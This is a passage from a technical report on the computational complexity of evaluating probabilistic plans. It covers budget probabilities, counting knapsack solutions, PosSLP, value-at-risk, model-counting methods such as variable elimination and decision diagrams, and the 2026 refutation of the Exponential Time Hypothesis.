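The expected cost is 3/2 + 5/2 + 8/2 = 8. Finding it doesn't require the table, because expectations add, whether or not the costs are independent. In any explicit model, the expected remaining cost from a state is the average, over the possible transitions, of the transition's cost plus the expected remaining cost from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and a program can solve the equations in polynomial time even if the model has loops and the costs have many digits.

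However, plans with the same expected cost can differ widely in how likely they are to exceed the budget. If the budget is at least 8 but less than 16, a plan that always costs 8 never exceeds it, while a plan that costs 0 or 16 with equal probability exceeds it half of the time. There are no similar equations for the probability of staying within the budget, because whether the next cost still fits depends on the total spent so far, and n steps can lead to 2^n different totals.

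### Counting knapsack solutions

If a plan has n independent costs that each occur with probability 1/2, its probability of staying within the budget is the number of sets of costs whose sum is at most the budget, divided by 2^n. Computer scientists call the problem of finding this number counting knapsack solutions, because each set is a way to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. Jin, Park and Saha (2026) note in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* that exact counting is #P-complete.

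The corresponding yes/no question is whether at least K subsets stay within the budget. Haase and Kiefer (2015) proved in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* that this question is PP-complete. Their hardness proof uses a Turing reduction, which may query an oracle many times, whereas the reductions described earlier translate one question into a single other question. A fast program for the budget question would still give a fast program for every problem in PP.

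The proof relies on an earlier result that counting the subsets with a sum of exactly T is #P-complete. The digits of large numbers can encode a formula. For (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), eight numbers are enough. Their first three digits stand for the variables and the last two for the clauses:

| Number | Role |
|---|---|
| 10010 | x₁ is true, which satisfies the first clause |
| 10001 | x₁ is false, which satisfies the second clause |
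| 01000 | x₂ is true |
| 01010 | x₂ is false, which satisfies the first clause |
| 00101 | x₃ is true, which satisfies the second clause |
| 00100 | x₃ is false |
| 00010 | filler for the first clause |
| 00001 | filler for the second clause |

The target T is 11122. No column adds up to more than 3, so nothing carries from one digit to the next. The first three digits of T are 1, so a subset that sums to T must contain exactly one value for each variable. Each clause digit must reach 2, and the filler supplies at most 1, so at least one chosen value must satisfy the clause. The chosen values determine which fillers are needed, so exactly four subsets sum to T, one for each satisfying assignment.

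A budget question concerns sums up to a limit, so counting the subsets with an exact sum takes two limits. Of the 256 subsets, 139 have a sum of at most 11,122 and 135 have a sum of at most 11,121. The difference, 4, is the number of satisfying assignments. In general, a program can find both counts by binary search, using budget questions, and then answer MAJSAT by comparing the difference with half the number of assignments.

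A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses leads to costs with up to 500 digits. The explicit model needs only about one state per cost, but the total spent so far can take far more values than anyone could list. The digits of that total store information that a compact model would store in Boolean variables.

Michael Garey and David Johnson included the budget question in their 1979 guide to NP-completeness, noting that nobody knew whether it was in NP. Its PP-completeness makes membership in NP unlikely, as it does for plan evaluation. Haase and Kiefer also applied their result to network routing, where each link on a path adds an independent random delay. Deciding whether the total delay stays within a limit with at least a given probability is also PP-complete.

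### Loops and PosSLP

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies Markov chains in which each transition has a whole-number cost written in binary and a run reaches a target state with probability 1. The cost problem is to decide whether the total cost meets a condition, such as being at most B, with probability at least τ. The condition may combine several limits.

If the chain has no loops, the problem is PP-complete. It is in PP because a probabilistic machine can follow a random run and add up the costs in polynomial time, as no run has more steps than the chain has states. With loops, a run can be exponentially long and still stay within the budget, for example by repeating a loop that costs 1 when the budget is 2^100. The machine still needs only polynomial memory, to store the current state and the cost so far. Since random choices add no power to machines with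 polynomial memory, the problem is in PSPACE.

Haase and Kiefer also proved that the general problem is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether the number computed by a short arithmetic program is positive. Such a program, called a straight-line program, starts from 0 and 1, and each line adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. It might compute 1 + 1 = 2 and then square repeatedly to get 4, 16, 256 and so on. After 100 squarings the number has more than 2^100 binary digits. *On the Hardness of PosSLP* (2023) points out that a number's sign is trivial to determine from its digits. But writing out the digits is impossible when a program ends by subtracting one number of this size from another.

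PosSLP also matters outside budget problems. *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) describes the equivalent problem of evaluating a straight-line program on floating-point inputs to k correct significant bits. A fast algorithm for PosSLP would therefore also give a fast way to compute those bits without rounding errors.

A Markov chain can imitate such a program because the numbers of routes through two of its parts add if a run can enter either part, and multiply if it must pass through one and then the other. To square a number, the chain uses a loop that takes the run through the same part twice. The digits of the total cost record how often the run has used each transition, so requiring a particular total selects only the runs that went through the parts as intended. The probability of this total is the program's value divided by a known, enormous number.

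The 2014 paper left open whether the cost problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) showed that it is in the counting hierarchy, which consists of PP, PP with an oracle for PP, and so on. This hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is smaller, so the cost problem is probably not that hard.

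Their proof groups runs by their Parikh image, a list p that gives the number of times p(e) that a run uses each transition e. Runs with the same list have the same cost and the same probability. If N(p) is the number of runs with list p, and Δ(e) is the probability of transition e, the probability of staying within the budget is

the sum, over all lists p with a total cost of at most B, of N(p) · Π Δ(e)^p(e),

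where Π stands for the product over all transitions. A classical result about directed graphs, the BEST theorem, expresses N(p) through determinants and factorials. These numbers may have exponentially many digits, but Haase and colleagues showed that the counting hierarchy is powerful enough to compute any single digit of them, and of the final probability. The exact complexity is still open, since the lower bounds are PP and PosSLP and the upper bound is the whole hierarchy.

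### Quantiles and value-at-risk

The τ-quantile of the cost is the smallest budget that covers the cost with probability at least τ. In finance, the quantile of a loss is called its value-at-risk. If the 95% value-at-risk is one million, then one million is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least 95%. In the example with costs 3, 5 and 8, the value-at-risk is 8 at the 60% level, 11 at the 70% level and 16 at the 90% level.

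Haase and colleagues give the example of an airport where 90% of passengers go through a standard check that takes 20 minutes. The others have a 15-minute first check, then possibly some 5-minute extra screenings, and then a final 10 minutes. After the first check and after each extra screening, the chance of another extra screening is 0.2. The mean is therefore 20.625 minutes, and 99.6% of passengers are through within half an hour. (The paper prints 21.3 minutes and 99.996%, which do not match the probabilities in its description.) To promise a time that 99.999% of passengers will meet, the airport has to allow 50 minutes, the shortest time for which the probability of needing longer, 0.1 × 0.2^6, is below 0.00001.

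Quantiles and budget probabilities are equally hard to compute, up to a polynomial factor. The τ-quantile is at most B exactly when the probability of staying within B is at least τ, so a program for either can answer questions about the other. A program for budget probabilities can find a quantile by binary search over budgets, starting from a budget that Haase and Kiefer's formula guarantees is large enough.

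Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, proved that computing a quantile exactly is PP-hard under Turing reductions, even for a fixed policy in a model with two states and one action. At each step a fair coin determines the next state. Being in state 1 at step i earns wᵢ/W, where W is the sum of all the w's, and being in state 0 earns nothing. The total reward is therefore a random subset sum. Because the rewards differ from step to step, the model's description grows with the number of steps, although it has only two states.

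The reduction tests whether at least M of the 2^n subsets have a sum of at most K by setting τ to (2M − 1)/2^(n+1), halfway between (M − 1)/2^n and M/2^n. The τ-quantile of the reward is at most K/W exactly when the answer is yes. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, with K = 8 and W = 16, M = 5 gives τ = 9/16 and a quantile of 8/16, so the answer is yes. M = 6 gives τ = 11/16 and a quantile that is also 11/16, so the answer is no.

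The level τ in this proof depends on the numbers in the problem, but a bank or a regulator would normally fix it in advance. Fixing τ doesn't make the general problem easier, because an extra random choice at the start can move the level, as it can move the threshold for a success probability. Suppose the plan with costs 3, 5 and 8 runs only with probability 2/15 and otherwise costs nothing. The probability of staying within a budget of 8 is then 13/15 + 2/15 × 5/8 = 0.95 exactly, so the 95% value-at-risk is 8. If only four of the plan's eight outcomes stayed within the budget, the probability would be about 0.933 and the value-at-risk would be higher.

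Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also considered the average of the quantiles over a short range of levels just below τ. Small changes in the model change this average less abruptly than they change a single quantile, but they proved that computing it exactly is also PP-hard. Their proof uses an extremely short range, of width 1/2^(n+1).

### Average deviations

The variance of the total cost, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is easy to compute for a Markov chain because the square of a sum expands into terms whose expectations again satisfy linear equations. In the example with costs 3, 5 and 8, the variance is 24.5.

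The mean absolute deviation averages the distances without squaring them, and is 4 in the example. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) proved in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* that deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is PP-hard under Turing reductions, even for Markov chains without loops.

The reason is that budget probabilities can be computed from average distances. The mean in the example is 8. If we measure distances from 8.5 instead, each of the five totals up to 8 is half a unit further away and each of the three larger totals is half a unit closer. The average distance rises from 4 to 4.125, an increase of half the difference between 5/8 and 3/8. The mean absolute deviation always measures distances from the mean, so Baier and colleagues alter the chain in two ways, one that makes its mean t and one that makes it t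 + 1/2. Comparing the two deviations gives the probability that the original total exceeds t.

Counting only the deviations below the mean doesn't help, because they always make up half of the total. Baier and colleagues proved a similar hardness result for expected rewards with a penalty proportional to any shortfall below a fixed target. The counterpart for costs is the expected overrun, which in the example is (3 + 5 + 8)/8 = 2 for a budget of 8 and (2 + 4 + 7)/8 = 13/8 for a budget of 9. The difference, 3/8, is the probability that the cost exceeds 8.

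### Keeping track of the cost so far

If the budget is a small number, a program can compute the probability of staying within it by dynamic programming. For every state and every possible cost so far, it stores the probability of that combination. It doesn't need to distinguish between totals above the budget. For the costs 3, 5 and 8 and a budget of 8, the table develops as follows (the other columns stay at 0):

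| After | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| third step | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

With S states and a budget of B, the table has about S · B entries. A plan with 100 steps and a budget of 50,000 euros, counted in whole euros, needs about five million entries, which a computer can easily handle. But every extra digit in the budget makes the table ten times larger, so the table for a 30-digit budget is too large to compute. Algorithms like this are called pseudo-polynomial because their running time is polynomial in the value of B but exponential in its number of digits.

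A reviewer can shrink the table by rounding. Rounding every cost up gives a lower bound on the probability of staying within the budget, and rounding every cost down gives an upper bound. For example, rounding 3, 5 and 8 up to even numbers gives costs of 4, 6 and 8 and a lower bound of 4/8, while rounding down gives 2, 4 and 8 and an upper bound of 5/8. The bounds will be far apart if many outcomes have totals close to the budget.

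The table also lets a planner choose actions according to the money already spent. In an example from Haase and Kiefer, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The planner then chooses between two actions. The first costs 3, and the second costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. Either action, if chosen regardless of the cost of the first step, keeps the plan within budget with probability 1/2. Choosing the first action after a cost of 1 and the second after a cost of 3 raises this probability to 3/4.

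This dependence on past spending makes planning harder than evaluation. Deciding whether some strategy stays within the budget with a given probability is PSPACE-complete for models without loops. If strategies that look only at the current state were always good enough, the problem would be in NP^PP, like the search for a small plan. Haase and Kiefer proved that the problem is EXP-complete for models with loops and general cost conditions.

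### Approximate counts

For large budgets, there are fast algorithms that approximate the number of knapsack solutions to within any chosen percentage. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) turns the table around. Instead of storing the number of subsets for each budget, it stores the smallest budget for each number of subsets:

| Number of subsets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
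|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest budget (costs 3, 5, 8) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 16 |

Five subsets fit within a budget of 8. A full table would have 2^n columns, but an approximate answer requires only a selection of them, with each column's number a small fixed percentage larger than the last. For 100 costs and an error of 1%, about 700,000 columns are enough, however many digits the costs have.

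*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains a simple version of a randomised method by Martin Dyer. The method scales the costs so that the budget becomes n², rounds them down, and uses an ordinary table to count exactly the subsets that fit the rounded problem. These include every subset that fits the original budget. At least one in n + 1 of them fits that budget, so a moderate random sample gives a good estimate of the proportion that do.

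Later work has made both kinds of algorithm faster. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the randomised method in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024) takes time n^1.5/ε² for a relative error of ε. The deterministic method by Jin and colleagues takes n^2.4/ε^1.4. It sorts the costs by size and assigns them alternately to two groups. In almost all subsets that fit the budget, the two groups contribute similar amounts, so the method can skip most combinations of the groups' totals.

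A deterministic scheme can also approximate the number of paths through a loop-free directed graph that stay within a total weight limit, and *Combinatorial decomposition approaches for efficient counting and random generation FPTASes* (2013) gives a faster version. When all runs of a loop-free cost chain are equally likely, the scheme approximates the probability of staying within the budget.

For a value-at-risk, it's better to approximate the probability of an overrun than the probability of staying within the budget. At a level of 95%, a relative error of 1% is almost a full percentage point in the probability of staying within the budget, but only 0.05 points in the probability of an overrun. The same algorithms can approximate the probability of an overrun when the costs are independent and each occurs with probability 1/2, because a subset exceeds the budget B exactly when the costs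 it leaves out sum to at most W − B − 1, where W is the sum of all costs. In the example this limit is 16 − 8 − 1 = 7, and the three subsets within it, with sums of 0, 3 and 5, are the costs left out in the three overruns.

Even a very accurate probability may leave the amount uncertain. If a plan costs nothing with probability 0.9501 and a million euros otherwise, its 95% value-at-risk is zero, but if the first probability is 0.9499, the value-at-risk is a million. A reviewer can use the approximation to get a range, from an amount that is certainly too small for the 95% level to one that is certainly enough. The range is narrow only if the probability of an overrun falls from clearly above 5% to clearly below it within a small interval of amounts.

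## Exact algorithms and the time they need

Several exact methods in everyday use are often fast, although PP-completeness makes it unlikely that any method can evaluate every plan in every compact model quickly. These methods all compute the same sum over runs, but they group the runs in different ways to avoid going through them one at a time.

### Backward recursion

The step-by-step method from the beginning of this report moves forward from the start state. One can also work backwards from the goal, with the recursion given earlier for the best unrestricted plan. A fixed plan leaves no choice of action, so there is no maximum to take. The probability that the last i actions lead from state s to a goal state is

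Vᵢ(s) = sum over s′ of t(s, a, s′) · Vᵢ₋₁(s′),

where a is the i-th action from the end. For the plan dig, dig, erect in the sand-castle model of Littman and colleagues, the values are:

| Actions still to come | From neither | From moat only | From castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| erect | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| dig, erect | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| dig, dig, erect | 7/16 | 1/2 | 1 |

The builder starts with neither, so the success probability is 7/16, as before. Working backwards takes about as long as working forwards, but the table also gives the success probability from every other start state and from every later point in the plan, which helps a reviewer reassess a plan halfway through.

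Probabilistic model checkers, programs that verify properties of random systems, use this recursion to find the probability of reaching a target within h steps. For models with too many states to list, they store the transition matrix and the vector of values as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests one variable at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds a number, and stores identical parts only once. It can be tiny if many entries are equal, but it needs a separate leaf for each distinct number.

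*Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges et al., 2021) gives an example in which this fails. There are n factories. Each day, the workers at factory i go on strike with probability pᵢ if they are working and return with probability qᵢ if they are on strike. The task is to compute the probability that all the factories are on strike at once within h days. Because every factory has its own probabilities, nearly every combination of strikes has a different probability, so the matrix contains exponentially many different numbers. Its diagram has 1.9 million nodes for ten factories, and the leading model checkers, Storm and Prism, did not scale beyond 15 factories. But if h is 1 and nobody is on strike at the start, the probability is just p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

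### How short rules create dependence

The factories don't influence one another, so we can find the probability that all of them are on strike on a particular day by computing each factory's probability separately and multiplying the results. This shortcut fails when rules connect the variables, even if each rule depends on only two of them.

Suppose the variables x₁, x₂, x₃, … start as independent fair coins, and an action replaces each xᵢ with "xᵢ or xᵢ₊₁". The new x₁ and the new x₂ are then each true with probability 3/4. Both are true in five of the eight settings of the old x₁, x₂ and x₃, so the probability that both are true is 5/8, not the 9/16 it would be if they were independent. They are correlated because both depend on the old x₂. If every action makes each variable depend on itself and the next one, then after k steps each variable can depend on k + 1 of the original coins,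 and any two variables up to k places apart share at least one of those coins, so after enough steps the variables may all depend on one another.

The sand castle example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. After dig, dig, erect, the probability of a moat is 9/16 and the probability of a castle is 7/16. The probability of having both is 3/8, or 0.375, but multiplying the two separate probabilities gives about 0.25. A program that kept only one probability per variable would therefore make errors when a later action or the goal involved both.

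In one of Holtzen and colleagues' test models, tasks arrive at random in eight queues, each with room for three. The rules are simple and the diagram for the transition matrix is small. But the probability of reaching the target differs so much from state to state that Storm could not store the vector of these probabilities compactly, and its symbolic method soon failed.

### Turning a plan into a weighted count

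A program can describe all the successful runs with one formula and add up their probabilities, instead of storing a number for every state. This is called weighted model counting. Each variable has one weight for being true and another for being false, and the weight of an assignment is the product of its variables' weights. The weighted count is the total weight of all satisfying assignments.

Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, use the formula (a or b) and (c or d) as an example. The weights for "true" are 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, and each weight for "false" is 1 minus the weight for "true". We can think of an event with two tasks and four helpers who attend with these probabilities. Nine assignments satisfy the formula, and their total weight is

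(1 − 0.25 · 0.7) · (1 − 0.2 · 0.4) = 0.825 · 0.92 = 0.759.

To translate a plan, we unroll it over time, with a separate copy of each state variable for each step. Every random choice becomes a coin variable with weights ρ and 1 − ρ. All other variables have weight 1 whether they are true or false, and clauses make each copy take the value that the rules prescribe. For dig, dig, erect, let d₁ and d₂ be the coins for the two digs. Let e₁ be the coin for building the castle with a moat and e₂ the coin for building it without one. The variables m₁ and m₂ record whether there is a moat after each dig, and c records whether there is a castle at the end. The formula then has four parts:

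- m₁ is true exactly when d₁ is true.
- m₂ is true exactly when m₁ or d₂ is true.
- c is true exactly when either m₂ and e₁ are true, or m₂ is false and e₂ is true.
- c is true.

The formula needs no variable for the moat after the last action because nothing depends on it. The weight for "true" is 1/4 for e₂ and 1/2 for each of the other coins. The formula has ten short clauses, and 8 of its 128 assignments satisfy it. The six with a moat have total weight 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, and the two without one have total weight 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16. The weighted count is therefore 3/8 + 1/16 = 7/16.

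Each run uses only one of the coins e₁ and e₂. The other coin doesn't distort the result, because both of its values occur and their weights add up to 1. The coins determine all the other variables, so no run counts twice. If a translation introduced variables that the coins didn't determine, we would need projected model counting, which counts assignments as one if they differ only in those variables. Fichte and Hecher place projected model counting in a class that is probably harder than #P.

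Planners have used this translation since 2007, when Probabilistic-FF appeared. It searches for a sequence of actions for an agent that cannot observe the results. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2011) explains that the planner uses weighted model counting both to represent what the agent can know and to guide the search, and reports that it was several orders of magnitude better than earlier planners of this kind.

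### Variable elimination and treewidth

A direct way to compute a weighted count is to remove the variables one at a time. Suppose four helpers each attend with probability 1/2, and the tasks need "x₁ or x₂", "x₂ or x₃", "x₃ or x₄" and "x₄ or x₁". If we draw a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause, we get a square.

Only two of the clauses contain x₂. If x₁ and x₃ are both true, x₂ can have either value, and otherwise it must be true. We can replace these two clauses with a table that contains 2 if x₁ and x₃ are both true and 1 in the other three cases. Removing x₄ gives an identical table. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives 2 · 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, so 7 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula.

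Removing a variable that has d neighbours in the graph produces a table with 2^d entries. The table connects all these neighbours to one another, so the order of removal matters. In a star-shaped graph, where one central variable shares a clause with each of 50 others, removing the centre first produces a table with 2^50 entries, while removing the outer variables first produces tables with only two entries each.

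The treewidth of a graph is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, if the variables are removed in the best possible order. It is 1 for any tree with at least two dots, such as a star, 2 for the square, k for a k × k grid, and n − 1 if all n variables are neighbours. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha use an equivalent definition in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*. They add lines until every ring of more than three dots has a shortcut across it, find the largest set of dots that are all connected to one another, and subtract 1 from its size. The treewidth is the smallest result that any choice of added lines can give. For the square, one diagonal is enough and creates two triangles, so the treewidth is 3 − 1 = 2.

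With N variables and a good elimination order, variable elimination takes time proportional to about N · 2^w, where w is the treewidth. A treewidth of 20 means tables with about a million entries, and a treewidth of 60 means about 10^18. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb, such as always removing the variable with the fewest neighbours.

If we remove the variables of an unrolled plan in order of time, the tables cover all n state variables, so we again have to update a probability for each of 2^n states. If we instead remove one state variable's whole history before going on to the next, the size of the tables depends on the horizon h. One of these two orders works well when a plan is short or has few variables. But in the example where each variable depends on itself and its neighbour, the graph of the unrolled plan contains an n × h grid, so every order produces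 a table with at least 2^n or 2^h entries, whichever is smaller. With 50 variables and 50 steps, that is at least 2^50 entries, which makes the method impractical even though each rule involves only two variables.

A formula with large treewidth can still be easy to count. A single clause with n literals makes all n variables neighbours, but it is false for exactly one assignment. Variable elimination uses only the pattern of connections, so it can take longer than necessary on such formulas.

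### Compiling the formula into a diagram

Another approach is to compile the formula into a binary decision diagram, which tests one variable at a time and ends in success or failure. For dig, dig, erect, four tests are enough:

| Test | If true | If false | Probability of success from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | success | failure | 1/2 |
| e₂ | success | failure | 1/4 |
| d₂ | go to e₁ | go to e₂ | 3/8 |
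| d₁ | go to e₁ | go to d₂ | 7/16 |

The program works upwards from the ends of the diagram and takes a weighted average at each test. The results match those in the table for backward recursion. The test e₁ appears only once, although two paths lead to it, because it doesn't matter which dig produced the moat. Holtzen and colleagues showed more generally that the diagram amounts to a compressed version of the tree of all runs if every state has at most two successors and the diagram tests the coins in the order of time. With |S| states and m coins per step, it has at most 2h · |S| · m · 2^m nodes. Its size grows only linearly with the horizon h, but |S| can be exponential in the number of variables.

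For the factories, each test concerns only one factory. The diagram therefore needs about 4n different probabilities, whereas the transition matrix contained some 2^n.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. For the formula (a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂) and … and (aₙ or bₙ), the diagram needs only 2n tests if each aᵢ comes directly before its bᵢ. If all the a's come first, the diagram needs about 2^n nodes, because it must distinguish every combination of a's that could be false.

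Compilers such as c2d and D4 produce more flexible circuits. When the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, the circuit treats the groups separately and multiplies their counts. Counting programs such as sharpSAT work in a similar way without storing a circuit. They choose a variable, try both values, split what is left into independent groups, and save each group's count for reuse. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) calls exact counters of this type the practical standard.

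Compiling a diagram may take a long time, but the diagram can then be reused, and each new set of probabilities requires only one pass through it.

### How well the programs do

Holtzen and colleagues built Rubicon, which translates Prism models into a probabilistic programming language that compiles them into binary decision diagrams. They compared it with Storm on a server with 512 GB of memory, using a single processor thread. One test modeled a group of factories that were all more likely to strike in certain weather, and each day's weather depended on the previous day's. Rubicon was orders of magnitude faster than Storm at a horizon of ten days, even though the shared weather meant that the factories were not independent.

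Another test used Herman's protocol, in which networked computers flip coins until the network reaches a stable state. Storm could exploit the symmetry when all the coins had the same bias, but its symbolic method failed completely when each of 17 or 19 computers had its own bias. Rubicon and Storm's explicit method were unaffected. For the eight queues, Rubicon was faster than the explicit method only up to a horizon of about 10. Rubicon was not competitive on several standard test models, and Holtzen and colleagues conclude that no single technique is best for everything.

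Rubicon can reuse a compiled diagram when the probabilities change. For 15 factories and 15 days, it took 40 seconds to compile the model into a diagram, and then about 4 seconds to evaluate the diagram for a new set of probabilities. Storm could not produce a reusable result within half an hour.

Researchers have held a yearly competition for model counters since 2020. According to Fichte and Hecher, seven to nine programs took part each year from 2021 to 2023, with separate tracks for plain, weighted and projected counting. In Soos and Meel's *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (2025), the program Ganak2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past competitions within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier program. These formulas come from many applications, so the results are little help in predicting how long the calculation will take for a particular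 plan.

Numerical precision also matters when a plan's probability of success is close to the threshold. Fichte and Hecher's overview distinguishes programs that calculate with as many digits as necessary from programs whose method is exact but which may round intermediate results.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these methods is fast on every formula. Before 2026, the best proven worst-case running time for counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF with n variables was about 1.64^n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas. If it is true, such bounds can improve only up to a point.

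In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity gives OpenAI's bound. For every fixed k, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The O in the exponent hides a constant factor, but the fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal research models found the core of the other algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That algorithm also counts the assignments, and a computer has checked a version of the proof.

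Dias and Lima explain the main idea of OpenAI's algorithm with the clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), which have five satisfying assignments. The clauses share x₂, so we can't count the satisfying assignments of each clause separately and multiply the counts. The algorithm first writes the count as a sum by scoring each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, multiplying the scores for each assignment, and adding up the products. It then replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T) · x₂ + T · x₃, which turns the sum into the straight line 5 − 2T.

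The line's value at T = 0 is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, and the problem splits into two easy ones. The clause (x₁ or x₂) has three satisfying assignments and the clause (x₃ or x₃) has one, so the line's value at T = 1 is 3 × 1 = 3. Its slope is −2, so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

Larger formulas give curves of higher degree, so the algorithm needs the height, the slope and further derivatives at several values of T. At these values, the variables fall into groups that affect one another only through a few summary numbers, such as how many variables in a group are true. The hard part of the proof is keeping the groups, the summaries and the number of derivatives small at the same time. An appendix to OpenAI's paper derives the better bound given above differently, by combining small tables along a network.

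Simpler proofs soon followed. Fortnow mentions two in his post, one by Ryan O'Donnell and one by Shiva Kintali, and recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported on an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

### Input sizes at which the new algorithms help

For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.71 (with natural logarithms), so a hidden constant of 1.5 would make the bound worse than trying all 2^n assignments. Dias and Lima calculated that the bound is below 2^n only above about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, and only above about 10^126 if it is 3.

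Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound just does an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with almost 40,000 digits. The version in the main text does the same below 2^(10^10) variables.

Anthropic's algorithm now becomes useful at smaller formula sizes, but these are still far too large to occur in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) examines the size at which the algorithm's proven bound overtakes the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the method lowered this size from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-CNFs in general, the estimate is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The paper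 also proves that no algorithm built on the same type of recursion can gain anything for general 3-CNFs below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants would not make this approach practical for them.

The new methods can be slower than the old ones. In a path formula, each clause connects one variable to the next, so the treewidth is 1 and variable elimination takes linear time. Dias and Lima showed that the simplest form of OpenAI's method takes time that grows exponentially with the cube root of n on these formulas.

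### Consequences for plan evaluation

Plan evaluation is still PP-complete. The proof of this does not rely on ETH, and the new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so they do not place any PP-complete problem in P.

The new bound does not guarantee a better worst-case time for plans, because the n in the exponent counts every variable in the unrolled formula, whether or not it is random. The nine-step plan for (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), for example, has three coins and six other variables. A translation also has to break up large decision trees to keep the clauses short. The standard technique, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, adds one variable for each logic gate.

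A much simpler exact method goes through all 2^r outcomes of the r coins and follows the plan for each. Suppose a family of plans has 20 determined variables for every coin, so the formula has N = 21r variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound is smaller than 2^r only if √log N / log log N exceeds 21, which requires N to have more than 22,000 digits.

If the number of determined variables per coin grows with the size of the plan, for example because the formula has about r · log r variables, there may be no gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solutions are connected parts of a network. For a network of n points, the natural formula has about n log n variables, which is too many for the new bounds to give subexponential time. Fortnow makes a similar point about Subset Sum, which is closely related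 to the budget questions for costs with many digits.

Two types of plan now have an algorithm whose running time is subexponential in the number of coins, which would be impossible if ETH were true. In the first type, which includes the organiser's event, every variable is a coin. In the second, the actions are very simple and the number of determined variables may be at most a fixed multiple of the number of coins. The older methods remain the better choice at any size that a reviewer will encounter.

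### Lower bounds after the refutation

Many papers prove that a problem needs a certain amount of time if ETH is true. These proofs are still valid, but they are no longer evidence of how much time the problem needs. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. It states that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of every CNF formula of length L in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))). The new algorithms do not contradict it, because they save less than a fixed power of the input size. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also lists the Satisfiability Hypothesis among the assumptions that remain open.

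Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent, and that the same approach works for counting. It also works for plan evaluation, because the reduction with the action evaluate turns a formula of length L into a model and a plan of about the same length. If counting satisfying assignments takes more than 2^(L^0.99) steps for some formulas, as the counting version of the hypothesis implies, then computing success probabilities takes nearly as long in the worst case. Answering the threshold question does too, by the binary search described earlier.

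One of the results that ETH supported concerned treewidth. It is about Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution by giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents". An unrolled plan is a network of this kind. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued in 2010 that a small treewidth is not only sufficient for fast computation but also necessary. Dániel Marx had proved a lower bound for constraint satisfaction problems on the assumption that ETH is true, and they translated those problems into networks while raising the treewidth by at most three. Their theorem states that if an algorithm could decide whether an event has positive probability in time

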